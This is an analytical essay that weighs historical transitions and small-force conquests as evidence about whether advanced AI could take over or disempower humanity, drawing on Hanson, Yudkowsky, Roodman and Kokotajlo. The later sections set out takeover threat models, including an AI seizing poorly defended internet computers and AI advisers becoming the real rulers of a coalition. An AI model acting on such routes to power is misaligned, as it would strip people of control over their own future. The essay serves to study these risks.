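# Past technological takeovers and resource exhaustion as evidence about advanced AI

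## The earlier transitions and what is being compared

A few times in human history, a new way of living has grown much faster than the old one. Foragers, who lived on wild plants and animals, spread from Africa over nearly the whole planet. Many people took up farming from about 10,000 years ago, and some societies industrialised from about 200 years ago. Each transition went badly for many who did not take part in it. The Neanderthals and other hominins (humans' close relatives) died out, and farmers took over most of the land that foragers had used. Industrial states conquered or absorbed much of the world, often using up animals, forests and soil as they grew.

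Researchers and commentators use this record as evidence about advanced AI, meaning systems that could do most of the work people do. Some find it reassuring, while others see it as a warning. The facts are less settled than either side usually admits, particularly for the oldest transition, where the growth figures are based on a few estimates.

### The three transitions

The earliest known fossils of *Homo sapiens*, from Morocco, are about 315,000 years old, according to *An economic model and evidence of the evolution of human intelligence*. *The Persian plateau served as hub for Homo sapiens* dates the departure from Africa to between 70,000 and 60,000 years ago, and the expansion across all of Eurasia to about 45,000 years ago. By 12,000 years ago people had also reached the Americas, and Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023) estimates that the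 world population was then about 4 million.

Farming arose independently in about a dozen places soon afterwards, according to *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis*, so any single date for it is a simplification. In *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024) estimated population from radiocarbon dates at archaeological sites, since more people leave more datable remains, and looked for when each region's curve shifted upward. The shift came about 10,400 years ago in the Middle East, about 6,400 in Europe, about 5,700 in East Asia and about 4,500 in South America. Australia's population curve also shifted upward, about 2,300 years ago, although people there lived mainly by foraging. Farming was evidently one of several causes of population surges.

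World population reached 1 billion soon after 1800 and is now about 8 billion. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted curves to population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found a break around 1693, where the speed of growth quadrupled. Yakovenko attributes the break to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The date is where two fitted curves cross, so it does not contradict the usual account, in which the Industrial Revolution begins a century later.

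In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled this history as a series of growth modes, long periods in which population or output doubles at a roughly steady rate. The doubling times below are his.

| Way of living | Start | World population | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 2 million years ago (*Homo sapiens* leaves Africa 70,000–60,000 years ago) | 10,000 to 4 million | About 230,000 years |
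| Farming | About 10,000 years ago | 4 million to 1 billion | About 900 years |
| Industry | About 200 years ago | 1 billion to 8 billion | About 15 years (output) |

Among foragers and farmers, population and output grew at about the same rate, because people lived near subsistence and extra output supported more people. Since industrialization, output has grown faster than population. The fastest doubling of world population, from 2.5 billion in 1950 to 5 billion in 1987, took 37 years.

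### Working out a doubling time

IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson's account for general readers, supplies the figures for the first row. About 10,000 protohumans grew to about 4 million people over roughly 2 million years, so the population multiplied by 400. The number of doublings is the power of 2 that equals 400:

log₂(4,000,000 ÷ 10,000) = log₂ 400 ≈ 8.6

Dividing 2 million years by 8.6 doublings gives a doubling time of about 230,000 years. Dividing 69 by a yearly percentage growth rate also gives the doubling time in years, so a population growing 0.04% a year doubles in a little over 1,700 years, and an economy growing 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years.

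The forager figure is an average that poorly describes any particular century. Hanson's series contains only two estimates from before 10,000 BCE, so no model fitted to it could show whether growth was steady, though it probably wasn't. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, point out that modern foragers such as the Hadza and the Ache have grown by 1–3% a year, a rate at which 100 people would become billions in under 2,000 years. Tax records of the Sámi, in northern Norway and Finland, show similar rates in good decades and sharp crashes in bad ones. The long-run average is tiny despite such rates most likely because populations repeatedly boomed and collapsed.

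The farming row has a different problem, which is that early farmers may not have outgrown the foragers of their own time. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, used 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people foraged, and compared the growth they implied with published rates for European societies that were farming or starting to farm. Both populations grew at about 0.04% a year. Tallavaara and Jørgensen's simulations suggest some caution, since the radiocarbon record smooths out short booms and tracks only the long-run average, which for foragers depends on how productive the environment is. A more favourable climate could have increased both populations together. *A model of long-term population growth* reports long stretches of growth whatever people lived on, and an extra interval of growth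 where they adopted farming, after which births and deaths moved back towards balance within a few centuries.

The doubling times of 900 and 1,700 years differ partly because they cover different periods. In Hanson's model, farming begins to dominate only around 4700 BCE, several thousand years after the first farmers, and the 900-year doubling time applies from then on. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* likewise finds farming's explosive potential hard to detect before the middle of the Holocene, the warm period that began about 11,700 years ago. The later start makes Hanson's number easier to defend but somewhat weakens the idea that growth was steady throughout the farming era. In Yakovenko's fit, population doubles about every 1,900 years until 3000 BCE and then growth accelerates, so no single rate describes the whole era.

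Some researchers doubt that separate modes existed. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each successive doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15, before slowing to 20 or more. This looks like continuous acceleration, in which a larger economy supports more people, who have more ideas and so enlarge the economy further. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined the premodern data behind this account and found very little support for it. One widely used set of estimates, covering 10,000 to 400 BCE, seems to derive from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel thinks a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution fits at least as well. A commenter on the post objected that a model of three separate modes has more adjustable parameters and still fits the better data after 1500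 badly.

Hanson's own results give that objection some support. When Hanson added the modes together, the fit needed an extra mode with no obvious interpretation, which doubled every 58 years from 1730 to 1903. A version that allowed gradual transitions did not need this mode, but it gave industry a doubling time of 6.3 years and did not have it take over until 2020. *A note on historical economic growth* calls the data ambiguous and argues that another acceleration is possible on either account. Nobody in the dispute denies that growth has been far faster since industrialisation than before. Hanson forecasts a further mode, with a doubling time of weeks, from these few jumps.

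### Successors, displacement and loss of control

We can learn little from growth rates about what happened to the incumbents, the people and species already in place. A successor is a group, species or kind of machine that can do what the incumbents do, but better or with fewer resources. Farmers were successors to foragers because they could feed more people from the same land. Displacement is the incumbent's loss of its share of land, resources or influence to a successor, by whatever means. In the Kemi Lappi region of Finland, peasant settlers began moving north at the end of the seventeenth century. By the end of the eighteenth, Tallavaara and Jørgensen write, the farming population had assimilated most of the local Sámi everywhere except Inari.

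Displacement is a takeover when the successor actively seizes control, as Hernán Cortés and his local allies did when they defeated the Aztec rulers of Mexico in 1521. Disempowerment is the lasting loss of people's ability to steer what happens to them, whether or not anyone seized it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people lose their influence over the decisions that matter, and they have no realistic means of restoring it. Losing a job to a machine does not meet these conditions. Historical examples are scarce because of the second condition, since peoples have often recovered control, as Indians did from Britain in 1947. Native American nations, which survived but have not regained most of their land, come closer to meeting it, though no past case covers humanity as a whole.

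Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and it has no historical example. It might or might not include a discontinuity, which is a jump in a measured trend equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, explains how to calculate the size of the jump. If a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a leap to 800 now would be 100 years of progress in 5 years, a discontinuity of 95 years. By this method, nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in energy released per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a jump of 2,085 years in message speed.

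Whether a technology counts as a large jump can depend on the measure. Nuclear weapons, for example, brought no clear advance in explosive power per dollar. Large jumps are uncommon. AI Impacts examined 38 trends that looked likely to contain them and found only ten events that produced a clear jump of more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Neither computer chess ratings between 1984 and 2018 nor AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program, showed a jump of even ten years. A trend can also change its pace permanently, which is closer to what a new growth mode means. Soon after the printing press arrived, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43.

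### AI in late 2026

The candidate successor today is a family of general-purpose AI models. More than a billion people use AI. As of December 2026, the strongest models work as agents, carrying out long tasks alone or in large teams, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research there. They are therefore already successors to people in some kinds of work, but not all, and the methods for aligning them with human intentions and monitoring them remain imperfect.

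### Two ways to argue from a precedent

One way to use the past as evidence about advanced AI is to count outcomes. An outside view is a forecast based on what happened in similar past cases, setting aside the details of the present one. The cases treated as similar enough are called the reference class. *Outside View of Singularity* takes the distinction between this method and reasoning from details from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. It recommends the outside view because errors accumulate quickly when people reason from the details of an imagined future.

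The difficulty is choosing which class of past events to compare AI with, because the method itself cannot settle where AI belongs. In an IEEE Spectrum essay, Hanson counts three growth eras, or five counting the growth of animal brains and of the universe, which leaves two to four transitions to generalise from. He also notes that fire, writing and computers did not change the basic rate of growth, so grouping AI with the great inventions implies a much smaller effect than grouping it with farming. Encounters between stronger and weaker populations form another class, but they are evidence about who survived rather than about growth.

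The alternative is to find a mechanism: to ask what produced the outcome in the past case, and whether the same cause is present now. Hanson's model contains a usable example. It combines the output of an old economy, x, and a new one, y, as

total output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the outputs of the two economies add up. Above 1 the economies act as substitutes, and the new one replaces the old one sharply; below 1 they assist each other, and the change is gradual. Hanson's estimate for farming was 2.4, which makes sense if farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labour. For industry it was 0.094, and Hanson's explanation is that better farming freed workers for factories while industrial technology improved farming. An argument from this mechanism can be made without many past cases, but it requires knowing whether AI will compete with people for the things they live on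 or make their work more valuable.

This approach has a persistent weakness, because mechanisms are easy to invent after the event. Counting can mislead too. The historian Ian Morris, in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a turkey that has eaten its corn safely every morning for 300-odd days and expects to do so again on Thanksgiving. Morris still starts from long-run trends, but wants to understand the forces that drive them and those that can break them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, relies less on precedents, treating them as "mainly heuristic" aids that show recurring patterns without implying that AI will repeat any of them.

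Both kinds of argument appear in the five main readings of the record. People who compare the transitions in order find that the gains from each spread more widely than those from the last, and take this as a reason to expect no single winner from AI. Others look to the conquests in which a small force brought down a large society, and ask whether an AI system could exploit the same openings. A grimmer reading is that a more capable successor takes the land and resources that others live on, whether or not it bears them ill will. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose control by small steps, with no coordinated grab for power. Sceptics reply that AI differs so much from farmers, empires and factories that the precedents are weak evidence about it in either direction.

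## The view that each transition shared its gains more widely

Robin Hanson made the main case for the reassuring reading in two blog posts in June 2008. Some people worried at the time that one AI, built by a small team, might improve itself within weeks until it could take over the world. Hanson agreed that those who start a new growth mode gain an advantage over everyone else. But the advantage seems to have become smaller each time, and he saw reasons for it to keep shrinking. The argument has four steps:

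1. The arrival of advanced AI belongs with the few changes that sped up growth as a whole, such as farming and industry.
2. In each of these, the groups that started first gained less over others than the first movers had gained the time before.
3. The causes of this decline still operate.
4. The next transition should therefore bring only moderate inequality, and one AI project should not take over the world.

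### How much the first movers gained

*History of Transition Inequality*, the earlier of the two posts, measures the advantage mostly in descendants. The arrival of humans was the most unequal transition by this measure. Our ancestors went through bottlenecks in which at most a few thousand individuals were the ancestors of everyone alive now, and later waves of people leaving Africa almost completely displaced earlier ones. The transition to farming was less unequal. In Europe, Africa and Bali, about 20–50% of the later population descended from invading farmers and the rest from locals, who learned the new techniques fast enough to survive.

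For industry, Hanson starts from Western Europe's share of the world's people in 1500, about 18%. He doubts that more than half of the people alive today descend from them, and concludes that they multiplied their share of descendants by less than 2.5. (Half divided by 18% is nearer 2.8, but the pattern is the same.)

The farming figure is outdated, since ancient DNA points to much fuller replacement in parts of Europe. The choice of measure is a more serious problem. One reader objected that the inequality that matters is in power, and Hanson notes that Western Europeans gained more in output than in descendants. Their states also came to rule much of the world, which no early farming people did. If gains are measured by territory, industry probably shared them less widely than farming did. The second step of the argument is therefore fairly strong about whose descendants survive but weak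 about who ends up in charge.

### Why the advantage might shrink

In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson gives three reasons for the decline. One is that people have become better at sharing information. If a group cannot share what it knows with outsiders, its discovery can spread only as the group itself grows and displaces others. A better brain spreads this way, because parents pass on their genes only to their children. But foragers can learn to farm by watching a neighbour plant seeds.

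Industrial knowledge spreads even further. Hanson notes in the growth-mode paper that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. The economy later reached the same pace. He cautiously suggests that the industrial mode might consist of specialists spreading knowledge through their networks, whereas farming societies mostly spread seeds and tools. If so, industrial economies grow quickly partly because knowledge spreads beyond the people who develop it.

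Another reason is interdependence, since it is easier to displace people you do not need. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe. Western Europe, which Hanson treats as a single economic unit, gained much more on outsiders. As trade connects larger areas, a small group should find it harder to leave everyone else behind.

In the same example, however, the protection covered only those inside the unit. Similar protection from advanced AI would depend on the owners of AI systems, or the systems themselves, still needing other people's work. They might not need it if machines could do nearly all of that work.

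### Counting generations

The remaining reason is that growth has sped up while human generations have stayed about the same length. Hanson supposes that a head start lasts for some fixed share of a doubling time, until others find similar innovations. A shorter doubling time then leaves the first movers fewer generations to outbreed everyone else.

To see the size of the effect, suppose a generation lasts 25 years and innovators raise 1% more surviving children per generation than their neighbours. After n generations, the ratio of innovators to neighbours has grown by a factor of 1.01ⁿ.

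| Way of living | Doubling time | Generations per doubling | Relative gain in one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 9,200 | Total displacement |
| Farming | 900 years | 36 | 43% |
| Industry | 15 years | 0.6 | 0.6% |

With a 1% advantage, a group of foragers that began as 1% of the population would make up 99% of it after about 920 generations, or 23,000 years, which is about a tenth of the foragers' doubling time. The 1% advantage is only an illustration, but any modest figure gives the same ordering.

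Hanson concedes that this reason is sensitive to changes in generation times, and considers the other two more robust. That sensitivity matters a great deal for AI, because software can copy itself in minutes. If a copy takes ten minutes and the economy doubles every month, there are 4,320 generations per doubling. If it doubles every three months, there are about 13,000, more than foragers had. By this measure the trend reverses, and AI looks more like the arrival of humans than the arrival of industry.

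Copying time is probably the wrong thing to count, though. Every copy needs a computer to run on, and chips and power stations take much longer than ten minutes to build. Once the copies fill the available hardware, they can multiply only as fast as the hardware does. Improvement also comes from new models, not from identical copies. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, came out 84 days apart in 2026. At that rate, a month contains about a third of a generation, less than industry's 0.6.

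The number of generations per doubling could therefore be anything from less than one to several thousand, so this reason gives little support to either side. Copying speed would matter most if spare hardware were freely available. Yudkowsky raised this possibility in 2008, when he suggested that an AI could seize the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs.

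### How Hanson's forecast has changed

A head start of a few months matters more in a fast transition than in a slow one, so the argument also depends on how fast the next transition would be. Hanson's forecasts have varied. He gave an early version in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a 1998 message to a mailing list, and another in the 2000 revision of his growth-mode paper. The best-known version is from the 2008 posts. He restated his position in a 2023 post, and the critical reply *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes that post at length.

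| Year | When the transition comes | How long it takes | Doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Within about 50 years | Not given | One month to four years |
| 2000 | Within a century | About six years in a worked example | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| 2008 | Perhaps overdue, and substantially so in a century | A few years at most | A week to a month |
| 2023 | Within a few centuries | About a decade | A few months or less |

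Part of the variation comes from the choice of model. When Hanson added the growth modes together, the possible values for the next doubling time ranged from about two and a half weeks to four years. The 2000 figure in the table comes from the model he prefers, which allows gradual transitions.

The 2008 figure contains an error. Hanson's essay in IEEE Spectrum reports that past transitions made growth 60 to 250 times faster, and concludes that an economy now doubling every 15 years would double in a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by those ratios gives about three weeks to three months, so the slower 2023 restatement is closer to what they imply.

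Hanson's estimate of the transition's length changed more, and this affects how reassuring his forecast is. In the 2008 essay, the economy starts doubling every year within three years of the first visible change, and might grow a million-fold over the next two years. In 2023 Hanson argued that a transition of about a decade leaves plenty of time for ordinary software testing to reveal when AI systems are not doing what their owners want. That argument is hard to make for the 2008 timeline.

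In 2023, Hanson also expected each AI venture to be a small part of the economy. He wrote that a few might suffer the equivalent of a coup, but humans as a whole would do fine. His latest statement, *AI is Acceleration* (February 2026), sounds less cheerful. It argues that most of the problems people have with AI are problems they have with the future, which AI might bring sooner. Descendants have always changed their values and eventually become able to win most conflicts with their ancestors. Hanson counts AIs as our descendants and expects them to do the same.

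He also expects that, once AI can replace nearly all human labour, wages will fall to the cost of running an AI, which is well below what a person needs to live. He recommends that people insure themselves against suddenly losing their jobs. The two positions are consistent because he had already predicted in the 2008 essay that most income would go to the owners of land and businesses, and that even a small part of this wealth could support people comfortably. Hanson's argument is about whether one developer ends up with everything, so even if a thousand firms shared the gains, people who own nothing but their labour could lose badly in the future he describes.

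### Yudkowsky's choice of precedents

In late 2008 Hanson defended his view against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in a long series of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve one another in private until it can enter and dominate most industries.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Despite this strong head start, the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

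Yudkowsky asked what distinguished Engelbart from the two earlier things that really had taken over the world: the first replicators, the self-copying molecules from which all life descends, and human brains. He did not count farming or industry. Farming, in his view, set "too low a standard", because farmers had the same kind of brain as foragers, whereas advanced AI would be a new kind of mind. If the right precedents are replicators and brains, the record looks much worse, because neither left serious competitors. Hanson accepted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other.

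Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. Unequal resources widen the gap, as do early wins that make later wins easier. Leaked information, shared standards and dependence on one another's products narrow it. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added some factors of his own, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought recursivity and the advantage that builds up from earlier wins together explained why brains took over and Engelbart did not. Hanson was unsure what "recursivity" meant, and saw no reason for AIs to build up more of an advantage than teams of people with tools.

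Each transition spread its gains more widely than the last, but every takeover involved a new kind of replicator or mind, and AI seems to belong in that group. There are too few cases to show which pattern is the better guide.

Hanson's explanation is more helpful. He attributes the wider spread of farming and industry mainly to information leaking more easily, whereas the advantages of a better brain could not leak at all. AI is a new kind of mind, but the companies developing it publish papers, sell access to their products and lose staff to one another. How widely its gains are shared therefore depends a good deal on whether one developer's advances reach the others, and there is now evidence about that.

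### The trouble with three or four cases

Hanson's argument also rests on few cases. Three transitions give only two steps of decline, which is a weak trend. Counting outcomes instead doesn't rule out a takeover by a single winner either. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from few trials, divides the number of cases with a single winner plus one by the total number of cases plus two. If farming and industry are two cases without a single winner, the chance of one next time is 1 in 4. Adding the arrival of humans as a case with a single winner raises it to 2 in 5. These estimates are very unreliable, but both are far from negligible.

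*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* doubts that the method applies at all. It gives the example of asking whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill everyone on Earth. You would answer by working out the effects of the blast, rather than ruling it out because past economic transitions took much longer than an explosion. It suggests that people decide whether a trend is relevant only after working out the answer by other means.

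A commenter, apparently Hanson, objected that the critic offers no other basis for estimating rates. He added that an AI becomes extremely intelligent only after it has pulled ahead, so its intelligence cannot explain why its owners failed to notice its early growth. Another commenter answered that developers had no good measure of dangerous abilities and nothing that would stop a training run if a model acquired them. Hanson's point about early growth seems good, but it concerns how AI development works and does not depend on historical evidence.

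In another reply to the 2023 restatement, a critic disputes Hanson's claim that large parts of the world took off together in past transitions, rather than one tiny part exterminating the rest. The critic points out that each transition began small: perhaps a few thousand people in East Africa for humans, 100,000 to a million in Mesopotamia for farming, and a few million in Britain for industry. AI development already uses comparable or larger resources.

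This is a fair correction, though it only partly answers Hanson. Farming had many separate origins, and most people in industrial societies today are not British. A new way of living can start small and spread everywhere without its founders displacing everyone else, and in these three cases only the first humans clearly displaced everyone else.

### Separate modes or one curve

If growth has simply accelerated all along, there may be no separate transitions to compare. Ben Garfinkel's criticism of the premodern data leaves that question open. David Roodman, in an article for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving, set out the case for a single curve, drawing on earlier work by Hanson and the economist Michael Kremer. In Roodman's model,

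growth rate = s × yᴮ

where y is the size of the economy and s and B are constants. If B is 0, the economy doubles at a steady rate. If B is above 0, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE, so each doubling takes 2^(−0.55), or about 68%, of the time of the one before.

Doubling times that shrink in this way add up to a finite total, so the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The actual population on that date was about 8 billion.

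Hanson reports that his growth modes fit the data with an average error of under 2%, against 10% for the best simple curve of this accelerating kind. The modes have more adjustable numbers, which makes a close fit easier, so a better test is to fit them to the data up to 1900 and see what they predict for the twentieth century. The simple sum of modes predicted that output would grow 35-fold, close to the actual 37-fold. Hanson's preferred version, the one that produces doubling times of about two weeks, predicted only 22-fold growth.

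When Roodman's curve is fitted to data up to 1700, output in 1820 is surprisingly high, and Roodman accepts that growth may have sped up in episodes. Garfinkel mostly asked whether B equals 1, meaning that the growth rate is proportional to output, while Roodman thinks the important question is whether B is above 0. Coefficient Giving describes a more modest position, that the past speed-up alone is reason to assign some probability to another large acceleration, even if we trust no particular model of the cause.

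If history followed a single curve rather than separate modes, Hanson's second step would be weaker, since it would be unclear who counted as a first mover and in what. His points about information and interdependence would be unaffected, because neither depends on separate modes.

### How fast AI advances spread

A reader of the 2008 posts pointed out early on that AI might be an exception to the trend of information leaking more easily. Farming and industrial methods are hard to keep secret because others can see the results and work out how to copy them. A developer who keeps an AI's code on its own servers gives rivals much less to work from.

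So far, rivals have kept up anyway. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Claude Fable 5.1, a model less than eight weeks old. None of the three companies had a lead that looked like the start of a takeover.

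Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are one measure of how far advances spread beyond the leading companies. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured their lag by finding when a publicly available proprietary model had first matched each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177.

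Other measures show similar delays, some of them longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted in June that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer delay in cybersecurity, where a lead could matter more than in most fields. The UK's AI Security Institute put that delay at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

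The lag may also be longer than it appears on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found open models 4–6 months behind on those with public data, but 8–10 months behind on those with private data. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the figure from private data is probably a better measure of real ability.

So far, these figures support Hanson more than Yudkowsky. But they date each advance from its public release, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka notes. A company that kept its best system to itself and used it for research would show no lead on any of these measures, and this is the situation the reader of 2008 had in mind.

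It is also unclear how much of the catching up comes from leaked knowledge. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to computing power, which grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period it covers. Shared algorithmic improvements made training only 7.5 times more efficient. Some developers needed up to 61 times as much computing power as others to reach the same ability, so a good deal of know-how evidently does not leak.

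If computing power explains most of the progress, the leaders may be level largely because several of them can afford similar amounts of it. That would be equality of resources, another item on Hanson's list, and it could end if one company pulled ahead in money or chips. Followers with less hardware do benefit as the computing power needed for a given ability falls. The same paper found that it fell by up to 8,000-fold for more modest abilities.

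Even a short lag could become decisive if growth sped up as much as Hanson expects. During a lag of L days, an economy that doubles every D days grows by a factor of 2^(L/D). At today's doubling time of 15 years, the economy grows about 1.2% in 93 days. In the same period, it would roughly double if its doubling time were three months, grow more than eightfold if it were one month, and grow about 10,000-fold if it were one week.

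A developer that grew at those rates while its rivals waited for its methods to reach them would be very hard to catch. Hanson avoids this conclusion by assuming that a head start lasts a fixed share of the doubling time, so imitation speeds up as growth does. If the economy doubled every month, followers who now take 93 days to catch up would have to do so in about half a day to keep the present ratio. They could hardly manage that unless AI did the copying and they already had the hardware to run the result.

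## The view that a small force can conquer a large society

Hanson found it reassuring that each AI venture would be only a small part of the economy. This assumes that a small force cannot defeat a much larger one. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at AI Impacts, argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) that small forces have done so, sometimes within a few years. He was answering researchers who thought an AI could take over only if it had more power than the rest of the world combined. They thought it would have to start with the resources of a major state or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. One version of the argument is that China is far more capable than any single person and still can't take over the world.

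### Three campaigns

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in the spring of 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He had left Cuba without the governor's permission. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its island capital, Tenochtitlan, had about 200,000. On the way to the capital, Cortés fought and then allied with the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs. The Aztec ruler, Moctezuma, let him into the city in November, and Cortés later took him hostage.

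In 1520 a Spanish force about twice the size of Cortés's arrived to arrest him. He marched to the coast, defeated it and took the survivors into his army. While he was away, the men he had left in the capital massacred Aztecs at a religious festival, and the city rose against them. The Spaniards fought their way out at night and lost 400 to 600 men. They recovered in Tlaxcala while smallpox spread through the country. For the final assault, in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders, and the city fell in August.

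Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 Spaniards. The Inca empire was larger than the Aztec one, but an epidemic had killed its ruler and his heir, and two other sons had fought a civil war over the succession. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet Pizarro, who had promised he came in peace. Pizarro's men ambushed him, killed his attendants and gave orders through him for months. Then they killed him, allied with some Inca generals and took the capital, Cuzco. Their puppet ruler, Manco Inca, escaped and led a rebellion that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake the city. Spain did not fully control the region until 1572.

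Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan how to seize the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons. He took Muscat in 1507 with about 500 men and six ships, then Goa in 1510 and the rich city-state of Malacca in 1511.

| | Cortés | Pizarro | Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europeans | About 500, later 1,000 | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
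| Opponents | An empire of several million | A larger empire | Several trading states |
| Epidemic | Began during the war | Came before the invasion | Played no part |
| Divisions he could use | Resentful subjects and neighbours | Civil war | Local rivalries |
| What he gained | The capital, then the empire | The capital, then the empire | Ports |

### Kokotajlo's four lessons

From these cases Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even though it:

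1. has only a tiny fraction of the world's resources and power;
2. has technology and cunning that are better than its opponents', but not much better;
3. knows very little about the place it is invading;
4. is divided by quarrels of its own.

The conquerors had serious quarrels of their own. Pizarro's men fought a civil war among themselves before they had secured Peru, and Albuquerque's rivals at home eventually had him demoted.

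Kokotajlo doubts that equipment alone explains the victories. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them all his weapons, trained them and gone home. He suggests that the victories also depended on strategic and diplomatic skill, which came from practice. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for about a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. Their opponents were facing this kind of invasion for the first time.

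If this is right, an AI might need only a modest lead over its opponents, including other AIs, and some people willing to follow its advice in order to take over. It would not need miraculous weapons or irresistible powers of persuasion. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a group of people with AI advisers defeats everyone else, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers.

### How large the technical lead was

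The claim of a modest lead is the weakest part of the argument, at least for the Americas. Historians disagree about which weapons mattered. The historian Matthew Restall, in a passage reprinted in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012), writes that guns did little because cannons were few and hard to move, damp spoiled the powder, and soldiers were lucky to fire once before using the gun as a club. He says the steel sword mattered far more, because it was longer than Andean weapons and less brittle than the obsidian blades of Mexico. A Times Higher Education reviewer, in *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, accepts the point about swords but thinks Restall plays down the Spaniards' other weapons.

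Camilla Townsend's *Burying the White Gods* (2003) describes a much larger gap between the Spaniards and the Aztecs than Kokotajlo does. Aztec archers could shoot six times as fast as the Spaniards could fire guns, but metal armour stopped most of the arrows. Three horses could turn a desperate fight into a rout. After retreating from the capital, Cortés fought his new campaign for several weeks before reporting a death among his men. Townsend accepts that the Spaniards came close to disaster more than once, but thinks that this expedition or a later one was bound to win.

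Kokotajlo describes the Spanish and the Aztecs as similar "on paper", since both were medieval, feudal societies. But people in Europe and Asia had been using iron weapons and cavalry for more than 2,000 years, and the Aztecs had neither.

In the Indian Ocean the gap was much smaller. The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that early modern Europe's overseas expeditions lacked its new tactics and large state armies. A review of his book *Empires of the Weak* in the Asian Review of Books adds that small bands of semi-private adventurers carried out most of the expansion, and that Europe had no real technical advantage over Asia before the eighteenth century. The Portuguese did have better warships, which suited a campaign against ports.

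Sharman's account supports Kokotajlo's claim that the forces were small, but it also suggests a limit to what such forces can win. They took empires in the Americas, where their lead was large, but harbours in Asia, where it was slight. A slight lead may therefore be enough to win something valuable, but not everything.

### Local allies and ships

By Kokotajlo's own figures, Spaniards made up between one in 80 and one in 200 of the army that attacked Tenochtitlan, and the two sides were roughly similar in size. Restall reports in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that native people saw the conflict as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. Recent historians consider it misleading to ask how a few Spaniards defeated huge armies, according to Dyck's *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (2024). They ask instead how the alliances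 formed and what each member wanted from them. Restall now questions even the phrase "native allies", because local leaders often started the alliances themselves.

This still leaves the puzzle of how roughly 1% of a coalition ended up ruling the other 99%. The ruling group later broke the treaties it had signed with the rest.

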